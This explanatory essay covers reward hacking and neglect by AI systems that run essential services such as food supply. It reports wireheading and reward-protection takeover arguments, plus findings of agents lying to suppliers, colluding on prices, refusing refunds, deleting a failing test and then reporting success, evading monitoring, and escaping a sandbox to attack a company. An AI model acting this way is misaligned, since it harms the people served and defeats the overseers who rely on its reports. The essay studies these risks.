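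Lenat let Eurisko edit its own rules. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau consider a system that can change only its own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the system's inputs and runs any program the system gives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. If the reward is one of the inputs, the system can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever.

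The system doesn't know at the start that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability *P* and expects honest work to earn an average of *r*. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). Using it is therefore better once

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the system switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. With a reward of 0.9, it may wait until it is 91 percent sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because a system that keeps exploring will become more certain.

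Ring and Orseau find that two other designs would also use the box. A system built to reach a goal would fake the observations that count as reaching it, and a system built to predict its inputs would give itself predictable ones. Only a system built to gain knowledge would not use the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it produced itself. But it would have no particular reason to deliver flour. All four systems are idealized mathematical models with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results informally.

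The reward-seeking system only has to forge its reward. It still sees everything else accurately and can plan, unlike a person incapacitated by a drug. In the basic version of Ring and Orseau's model, nothing can harm the system, so it has nothing left to do. They then allow the environment to alter the system's code, and work through a special case in which the system either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that always gets zero reward. In that case, the best policy for a reward-seeker is the same as for a system whose only task is to survive.

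### If the system goes idle

If an AI system running an essential service went idle, the service would stop too. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) describes the extreme case, in which a single AI takes control of the whole Earth and then halts. Everything it controls stops, which may include critical infrastructure and the defences against other AIs. Some of its robots might instead keep running without supervision, and military drones could start wars. The more advanced the AI has become, the more dangerous its halt could be.

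Turchin and Denkenberger attribute such a halt to technical faults or philosophical problems. A hardware failure might corrupt the AI's goal, or the AI might introduce an error while rewriting its own code. It might also conclude that its goals are arbitrary and stop pursuing them. Another possible cause is reward hacking. An AI that repeatedly rewrites itself could hack its reward function at any stage, so the risk accumulates. It would then either stop acting on the outside world or keep building more memory to store an ever larger score. They consider a halt at this late stage improbable but don't estimate its probability.

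If an AI that runs only one country's freight stopped working, that freight would stop too, which could cause a food disaster there. A worldwide stoppage is harder to cause, because it would require either a single system in charge everywhere or many copies that fail at about the same time.

The main reassurance is that people can replace a system that does nothing. They would also notice that it had stopped as easily as they notice an ordinary breakdown. Lenat lost some nights of computing when Eurisko failed, and then he changed the program. Yampolskiy reports the view that nobody would pay for machines that ignore orders. He also describes a kind of natural selection, in which machines that wirehead stagnate while their competitors improve.

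Replacing a failed system offers less protection in farming, because crops must be sown at certain times of year. If the system fails during sowing and the ministry needs six weeks to replace it, the country may lose most of a harvest unless a fallback can take over sooner. Competition removes only systems that fail while they still have competitors. A food system might behave well for years because it had no access to the ledger, win the national contract, and then get that access. Yampolskiy himself expects selection to fail once a single superintelligent system dominates.

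A system that can foresee its own replacement has a reason to keep working. While the ministry can still switch it off, continuing to deliver flour may be the easiest way to protect a false score. A system would falsify its reward and then simply stop only if it were capable enough to run a food supply but failed to anticipate the ministry's response or gave it no weight. This is possible, for instance in a system that considers only tonight's score. Greater foresight makes a system less likely to simply stop, but it also makes a much worse outcome possible.

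### If the system protects its reward

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) warned that a system that learns from reward has an incentive to gain power so it can intervene in its own reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) developed this into an argument that starts from a magic box.

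The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the system as its reward. This setup sets aside the problem of the incomplete reward, because the number accounts for everything that matters. The system has to learn what its reward depends on, and two explanations fit everything it has observed. The reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number that reaches the camera.

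To find out which is right, the system can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper. Hutter and Cohen write in The Conversation that the system would from then on try to maximize the number its camera records. In a version from a University of Oxford article, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the reward depends on a camera detecting a smile, and the system glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

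The conclusion that this would be fatal rests on six assumptions, which in plain words are roughly these.

1. A sufficiently advanced system can think of at least the explanations for its reward that people can think of.
2. It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
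4. Testing the explanations costs it little reward.
5. With enough ways to act, it is possible for a system to gain lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced system would probably beat people in a contest for that control, if winning is possible.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the second and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 a night, the system expects to run for 1,000 more nights, and it gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1 percent. By trying the paper test, the system would lose at most one night's reward, 0.6. If the camera explanation is true, the system gains about 0.4 on every later night, or 400 in all, so the expected gain is about 4 and the test is worth doing. With only ten nights left, the expected gain would be about 0.04, too little to justify the risk. The argument therefore applies to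 systems that plan far ahead.

The third assumption is harder to assess. Designers could teach the system that covering the camera earns nothing, by watching for paper and lowering the reward whenever they find it. But the lowered reward still reaches the system through some wire or memory cell, and the same question arises about that wire or cell. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal itself was what people wanted. A designer would therefore have to build in the intended explanation.

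In the last stage of the argument, once a system sees a 1, it can improve its position only by making it more certain that it will keep seeing a 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the danger a little further. The system therefore competes with people for all usable energy. According to the Oxford article, a sufficiently advanced system would leave people no energy to grow food.

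This stage depends on the system having no other goal. Suppose its defences have cut the yearly chance of losing the camera to one in a million, and another power station would halve that chance. A system with no other use for the power station would use it even for so small a gain. Even a small penalty for using energy would eventually make the system stop, but the ministry can't impose one through the score once the system controls the score. It would also be foolish for a system to fight if it wasn't sure of winning, because fighting endangers the camera. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth and sixth assumptions, which describe a system much more powerful than a freight scheduler.

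In a prize essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns probabilities to the assumptions and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35 percent. That figure is his own judgement, and anyone who finds one of the assumptions less likely than he does will get a lower number from the same argument.

In a famine that came about this way, people would starve because the system had taken control of resources they needed. This would be a form of takeover motivated by wireheading, rather than neglect in the strict sense.

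Cohen and colleagues also discuss several remedies and their worries about each. One is *myopia*, or building a system that considers only its immediate reward. A myopic food system has no reason to fortify anything for next year, but it also has no reason to save seed. The ministry could score each night's plan by a forecast of the next harvest, but the forecast is only a proxy for the harvest. Another remedy is to train the system to imitate experienced dispatchers, so that it has no reward to seize.

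### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects a step that comes before all six assumptions, namely that a system trained with reward will pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes how a system works but does not necessarily become its goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes active in the robot just before it, such as recognizing rubbish and steering towards the bin. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has not strengthened anything that would lead it to do so. It may end up with something like a goal of putting rubbish in bins.

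On this view, a clever robot could work out that the button produces reward and still not press it, just as a person can believe that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse to try it. A critic who holds this view can accept that an advanced system would think of the camera explanation but question why that would motivate it.

One reply is that some systems do choose their actions by predicting reward, and Cohen and colleagues' argument is about those systems. Turner's argument is mainly about methods that adjust a system directly after each reward, without an explicit plan to get more of it. Another reply is that a system can learn to press the button by accident. If the robot bumps into it once during training, the resulting reward makes the robot more likely to do so again. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites a finding by Denison and colleagues that language models trained in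 settings with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward. Training on thousands of unrelated tasks might also teach a system to pursue the score, because the score is the only thing the tasks have in common.

If Turner's argument is right about the systems people actually build, it removes most of the danger that a system will guard its reward, but only some of the danger that it will neglect its work. Once a system habitually writes 1 in the ledger, its reward no longer depends on making deliveries, and it can develop that habit by accident. Fortifying a camera against asteroids, however, requires a goal.

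### Systems with goals about the world

Other researchers accept that systems will have goals and argue that a good planner would refuse to wirehead. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro on a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible. The machine records its wins in a counter, which it could increase without playing. But if it represents winning correctly, it will predict that a version of itself that edits the counter would play less chess and win fewer games, so it has a reason to prevent that change.

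*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, turns this idea into a design rule. The system judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would alter the function. Suppose the food system considers rewriting the program so that every day scores 1. The current program scores that plan zero because it would lead to no shipments, so the system leaves the program alone. The rule by itself doesn't stop a system from falsifying the program's inputs. If the current program scores whatever the ledger contains, false entries still score well.

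The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes defining a system's goals in terms of its model of the world. A system whose goal is "the villages have flour" would gain nothing by editing the ledger, because its model would still show villages without flour. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this approach requires an accurate model, and adds that a bad model causes simpler disasters than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

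Yampolskiy replies that no system can perfectly predict the results of changing itself. If it is right 99 percent of the time, one such decision in a hundred will be wrong, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would err at once. This argument overstates the problem, because very few of those decisions would concern the system's own goals, and a system that always declined to change its goals could avoid this kind of mistake.

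A stronger objection is that somebody must first give the system a goal about the world. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says there is no clear way to turn the words "make the world better" into a program that picks actions accordingly. Language models have weakened this objection because they act on written instructions, often sensibly. But developers also use rewards to train them to do so, which raises Turner's question about what goals such training produces.

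A system that would never tamper with the ledger could still starve the hill villages. If its goal is the actual market value of shipped goods, it will not fake shipments, but it will keep replacing millet with almonds.

### Experiments with systems that can set their own reward

The delusion box closely resembles a small game in which an agent is supposed to water tomato plants but can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on a text version. GPT-5-mini collected an average apparent reward of 13.26, but its true score for watering was 3.41 out of a possible 15 or so. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, showing no sign of using the bucket.

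Çağatan and Zhao deliberately left the goal out of the instructions, so a model that used the bucket may not have known that the tomatoes mattered. In a different game, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct its objective raised its true score from −9.06 to 21.96, still about half the maximum. The tomato result is poor evidence that a model would knowingly abandon a crop, though it does show how far appearances can differ from reality.

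Africa and Ting tested the incentive more directly by training two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, that could grade themselves. The models had three tasks, which were deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence. The experiment had three conditions, and each run lasted 500 rounds.

- *Control*: an outside check of the answer set the reward.
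- *Honest*: the model also graded its own answer, but the outside check still set the reward.
- *Self-grading*: the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the model's control over its reward. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The quality measure, ROUGE, counts the wording that a summary shares with a reference summary, not how many summaries are right.

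The gap between the grade and the measured quality was about 0.92 with self-grading and 0.55 in the honest condition, so more than half of it appeared without any incentive to cheat. Some of that may come from the measure, since ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary worded differently from the reference. The fall in quality from 0.20 to 0.05 is better evidence of neglect, because the reward no longer depended on quality. The effect was much smaller on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. The gap was about 0.20 on film reviews, and Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

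A model could produce these results without pursuing reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior precedes a high reward, and a model that happens to write a high grade gets a high reward. Cheating was also very easy in the experiment, because the grade was part of the answer the model had to give and the model didn't have to break into anything or deceive anyone. Africa and Ting note that larger models might not cheat, or might cheat more subtly. They found that removing the model's control over the reward eliminated most of the incentive to cheat, but they warn that a model might still inflate its grades if it realized that they influenced decisions about its use.

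In a November 2026 study of a different kind of system, Metoyer asked whether capping the reward helps. The agents were small programs that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, they earned extra reward for relieving artificial "needs" that grew over time. In one version, an additional action reset all the needs at once. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the number of successful runs fell from 20 out of 20 to zero.

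Surprisingly, giving up the task was a bad strategy even by the agents' own reward. Metoyer proves that relieving needs can never earn more than 0.75 in an episode. The agents with the reset action earned about 0.7, but they could have earned at least 1.46 by using it once or twice and then finishing the task. Tampering is the best policy in Africa and Ting's proof, but here it kept the learning algorithm from finding the best policy.

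A small penalty for each press fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. This suggests that even a partial obstacle to tampering could be worth having in the food system, as long as the system can't also erase the penalty.

The agents' behaviour was closer to aimlessness than to addiction. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door, and their choices stayed nearly random. In one setting they pressed the reset action less often than chance. Metoyer had predicted that agents would first learn part of the task and then lose it, but found this in only 7 of 77 runs. The experiments therefore offer little evidence that a system would do its work well for years and then stop. That is the failure a ministry has to worry about, since it would presumably not hand its food supply to a system that had never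 learned to deliver food.

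## How AI agents behave when given lasting responsibility

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course and earn points by hitting targets. *Rogue AIs*, a 2023 essay on how people might lose control of AI, recounts that the system found a spot where it could hit three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more than it could have by following the course.

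The essay also describes a proxy that did harm in a real service. Software for finding patients who needed extra care relied partly on how much each patient's care had recently cost. Less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software gave considerably sicker black patients the same risk rating as white patients. It picked out fewer than half as many black patients as it should have. The hill villages in the food example lose out in much the same way.

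Neither system had to keep anything running from month to month. Most of the evidence on such ongoing work comes from *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks through a series of actions, using tools such as email or a bank account.

### Shops run by agents

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and named the agent Claudius. According to Willison's *Project Vend* (2025), they told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web and keep notes, and it emailed people when the shelves needed filling. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers but ignored profitable opportunities,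 and that Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" to run such a business.

Anthropic later blamed much of this on missing tools. For a second phase, it gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, to make it less likely to sell at a loss. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that within about a year, Andon Labs had moved on to whole shops and cafés.

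A café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona hires them, orders supplies and sends instructions. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a capable start, in which Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor tables. But on some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though part of that went to setup costs.

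Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the limited *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no memory of having placed it. Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, had a similar problem. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), someone first had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself.

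Neither business had become profitable by the autumn. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reported in September that Andon Market was losing money, although its employees were satisfied. In November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, adds that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. In a newer trial, agents invent their own businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 of these businesses, run by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Early figures from December 2026 show that they had made 12 sales in total and that all 15 had lost money. Most new businesses lose money at first, so those figures don't mean much yet.

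Simulations allow a fairer comparison with people, who can play the same game. *MerchantBench* put eight language models through 48 simulated years of running an online shop. The best combination of model and software finished with 27.3 percent of the average net assets reached by human participants. According to the paper, an agent can keep running all year without managing the business throughout. Some gradually stopped acting. Others attended to fewer and fewer things, did not respond to delayed results of their decisions, or wrote a wrong assumption into their notes and then relied on it.

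Slow feedback is probably the most worrying of these for a food system. When a café's bread arrives late, it affects one day's sandwiches and everyone there knows by lunchtime, but if a food system fails to set aside seed, nothing looks wrong until the next sowing.

### What the best agents do for money

Andon Labs also runs a simulated business, where agents do much better. Their performance was erratic in the original 2025 version. The Decoder's *AI swings from business smarts to paranoia* reports that some beat a human player while others drifted into conspiracy theories. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent has to find wholesalers, haggle by email, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for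 refunds. A year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The best models work at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of the decline in activity that *MerchantBench* found.

The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. A refund costs money and earns no credit in the score, so the test repeats the ministry's mistake on a small scale, with customers who complain in the position of the hill villages.

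Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported how several recent models behaved and how much they earned.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games against other models |
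| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about thirty times |

The theorem on incomplete rewards would predict the refused refunds. It explains the top row less well, because the model that made the most money did so without lying. Dishonesty doesn't seem to have been necessary for a high score, and the models that used it mostly earned less than the one that didn't.

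Still, an owner who looked only at the accounts might well pick a dishonest model. GPT-6 Sol earned 93 percent as much as Astra, and its fees for a simulated year were $104, compared with $810 for Astra. A ministry that compared food systems by score and price would have the same incentive, and it could not learn from either number about the refunds or the stock that should have come off the shelves.

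Price-fixing by AI agents would do more harm if they sold flour rather than crisps. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. If several AI systems selling food kept to such an agreement better than these models did, all their scores could rise while poor customers could not afford to eat.

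### Forgotten work and unprofitable work

Mona's missing bread and Opus 5.5's refused refunds both left someone without something they were owed, but the causes were probably different. Andon Labs distinguishes lies from memory slips by counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

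A similar check works for neglect, but it covers both whether the duty was still in the system's context and whether dropping it raised the score. The bread order was probably no longer in Mona's context, and missing it lost the café sales, so the pursuit of profit is a poor explanation. It is a more plausible explanation when the system refuses a refund, because the customer's request is in the inbox and refusing it keeps money in the account.

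An agent that forgets tasks needs a different repair from one that drops unprofitable work. Better notes, a reminder or a larger context window should help an agent that forgets. Progress of this kind has been fast. Grok 4.3 ended its simulated year with an average of $35, and Grok 4.7, a few versions later, ended with more than $10,000. But the same improvements could lead an agent that drops unprofitable work to drop more of it, because it would notice more of the work that is unprofitable.

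An agent that forgets its duties also tends to reveal the problem by losing money, and a ministry would be unlikely to hand the national food supply to a system with Mona's accounts. The exception is a duty that comes up rarely or has delayed results, such as looking after seed. An agent could keep a good record for years before forgetting such a critical task. Refusing refunds is also harder to detect from the accounts, because it leaves them looking healthy from the start.

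Some cases are hard to classify. If an agent keeps careful notes on prices and none on complaints, it will forget the complaints, partly because of how it is scored.

### Fish, several needs at once, and cucumbers

Unlike a vending machine, farmland and fisheries can't be restocked just by buying more. GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they can discuss how much to catch before each decides, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit.

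The agents can therefore take 50 tonnes a month in total, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, which is 20 percent more, the lake falls to 40 tonnes and recovers to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes and empty the lake, which holds only 40.

Even the best model in the study kept its resource going for the full year in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Piatti and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on agents not working out how their choices would affect the group over time. Agents did considerably better when each was asked to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. By the check above, the failures look more like incompetence than the pursuit of a score, because an empty lake also ends the agents' own catches. The models are now more than two years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about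 current ones.

In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested AI models on keeping quantities near their targets over many steps, sometimes several at once. Biologists call this kind of regulation *homeostasis*. A body needs to stay near a certain temperature, and being far above it is as bad as being far below. Food is partly similar, since a population needs a certain amount each day, and a double ration tomorrow does not make up for nothing today.

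The models often balanced the quantities for a while. Then, in some runs, a model began increasing one quantity without limit and ignoring the others, and it usually did not recover. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that this is more specific than ordinary confusion, because the errors consistently favored maximizing a single quantity. They suggest that the models appear to balance several goals but have an underlying bias towards pursuing one. That is a bold conclusion to draw from a simple numerical game, and a model that copies the pattern of its own recent actions might behave similarly.

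The result is interesting here because the work went well before it collapsed. Metoyer looked for this pattern in much simpler agents and seldom found it, and a ministry would not see it during a trial period. However, the leading models on Vending-Bench 2 complete a far longer and messier task without their performance declining.

AI systems have also managed real crops. In 2018 Wageningen University in the Netherlands ran a contest in which five teams used AI to control the climate and watering of greenhouse cucumbers remotely for four months. Experienced growers ran a comparison greenhouse in the usual way, and one of the five teams beat them. This is good evidence that software can tend a crop, at least with people there to handle the plants. It is weak evidence about neglect because net profit was a large part of the score, so letting the plants die would have hurt a team's result. In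 the food country, the same danger would arise only if the score rewarded something other than the staple crop.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker includes a measure of reward hacking on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

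Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with whatever scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An AI system that manages a food supply could similarly get rid of the food reserve if ordered to free up silo space.

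Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent. The rates were between 8.0 and 19.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 models, and between 16.6 and 44.1 percent for the four models whose weights anyone can download. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The uncertainty is large (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but it can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

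*Rogue AIs* argues that more intelligent systems will be better at gaming a proxy. That may well be true, but so far they don't always game proxies more often. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor in 4.1 percent, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers seem able to lower the rate when they try.

A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating over a long period. If an AI running a food system did one task a day and cheated on 0.8 percent of its tasks, it would cheat about three times a year. At 62.8 percent, it would cheat about 230 times. Most of those shortcuts would not cause anyone to starve, and a country could cope with three bad delivery plans a year if they affected different places.

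The average cheating rate doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in one scenario or spread across many. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated 4 percent of the time in each. The first would be far worse to depend on for food, because the same village would miss its flour every night. Someone choosing a system to delegate to would learn more from the results for each scenario than from the ranking.

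Agents also misreport their work in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software for people. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent that was supposed to update a set of automatic tests deleted a test it could not get to work, then reported that it had updated the tests. An agent running a food system might similarly remove a difficult delivery from the plan, so that the plan showed every delivery as complete.

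Chasing a score can also lead to behaviour much more aggressive than neglect. Faisal describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in pursuit of a score. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another traded more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

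### Whether a system that runs farms would know that people must eat

Many people find the neglect scenario implausible. They expect a system that can plan a harvest and route ten thousand trucks to understand that a food supply is meant to feed people, and they don't see why it would keep shipping almonds.

Current language models can explain famine, list its warning signs and describe how poor districts lose out when food goes to the highest bidder. They can also explain what a clean kitchen is for, which a kitchen robot that pours cleaning fluid down the sink might not understand. An argument that depends on the system being unable to understand its task is therefore out of date.

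The problem is that agents don't always act on what they understand. Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda, but thirteen steps later it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, even though the true price was in its context. The agents in Zhang's study sometimes reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same gap when it looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI counts breaking an explicit rule or going outside the scope of the task as cheating. It did not ask any model to cheat, and treats its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor misses some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized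 the rules but made exceptions for itself.

*AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs' Safety Report* describes an example from a real business that is closer to public safety. In 2025, an agent running on the model GPT-OSS gave false information about fire-hazard documents. A rule against fabricating data obstructed a goal the agent had. The agent's reasoning shows it considering the rule and then arguing that the rule did not quite cover what it was about to do.

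Knowing the rules can still make an agent less likely to break them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 8.5 percent with a strict warning, a few sentences long, that listed what they must not do and said that cheating meant failure. But eight of the models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often when given a warning.

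The vending results need a similar qualification because the instructions told those agents that only the bank balance counted. A model that refused a refund may have correctly understood what its employer wanted, and it might behave differently if the instructions said that the machine existed to serve the customers. Keeping two dollars is also far less serious than letting a village starve, and none of the tests above made a model choose between its score and somebody's life. A model trained to avoid serious harm might well give up the score. GPT-6 Astra gave up whatever it could have gained by lying, even though only money was at stake.

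The objection has some force for a food system built on a current model, which would probably feed the hill villages if someone asked it to. It has much less force if the system's instructions or training single out shipped value, since models often pursue the score they are given even when they can explain what is wrong with it. The objection also fails if the system doesn't know that the villages are hungry.

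In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model suspected throughout the simulated year that it was being tested, and recalled details of the published paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

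The model was right that the suppliers and customers were simulated, but this belief makes its conduct hard to interpret. A model that thinks nobody is real might refuse refunds that it would pay to an actual person, or it might behave unusually well because it expects to be graded. Mistaking a real situation for a simulation would be worse. A system in charge of a real food supply could fail to send food because it took reports of hunger for part of a test, even though it knows that people must eat.

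## How food, power and water come to depend on AI

The neglect scenario can happen only if AI systems have authority over food, power or water and people can no longer do the work themselves. As of December 2026, AI systems make many small decisions in these services, but no country is known to have given them control of an entire service.

### What AI systems decide today

An AI system that gives *advice* produces a forecast or recommendation, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. Under *supervised control*, a person approves each action or watches it happen and can stop it. Under *unsupervised control*, the system acts and nobody reviews its individual decisions. The table below gives typical examples of each. Some of the software in the last column is ordinary automation with a machine-learning component for computer vision or forecasting.

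| Service | Advice | Supervised control | Unsupervised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | What to sow, when blight is likely | Driverless tractors that a farmer can stop by phone | Sprayers that pick out weeds, robots that milk cows |
| Food logistics | Sales forecasts | Orders that a shop manager can change | Routine restocking, warehouse robots |
| Electricity | Forecasts of demand and outages | Suggested actions that an operator approves | Charging batteries and selling their power |
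| Water | Likely leaks, tomorrow's demand | Pump schedules that an operator approves | Pumps and air blowers adjusted within fixed limits |

Some of the best-documented uses of AI in essential services are in electricity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in use. One forecasts the charge left in the grid's batteries, and the other forecasts demand from large customers who can vary their consumption. The forecasts are for between two hours and a week ahead, and people decide how to act on them.

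ERCOT is also building a tool to catch wrong market prices. Most of these come from faulty data fed into the program that tells power plants how much to generate, and the existing checks could miss some errors for more than six months. The program is conventional software that follows rules people wrote, and grids have long run this way without anyone approving each instruction. It would be a bigger change for a learned system to take over the judgements that operators still make, such as which districts to cut off in an emergency. ERCOT suggests that language models could recommend such cuts, but warns that they are not reliable enough for critical uses without expert oversight.

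Other grid projects are similar. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, describes tools for forecasting, planning maintenance and supporting control-room staff in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) that the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools to help operators in real time. ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on planning new grid connections, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

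These descriptions may miss some uses, because even regulators lack a full list. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to report every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* gives some known examples, including predicting outages and checking drone images for plants growing too close to power lines. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

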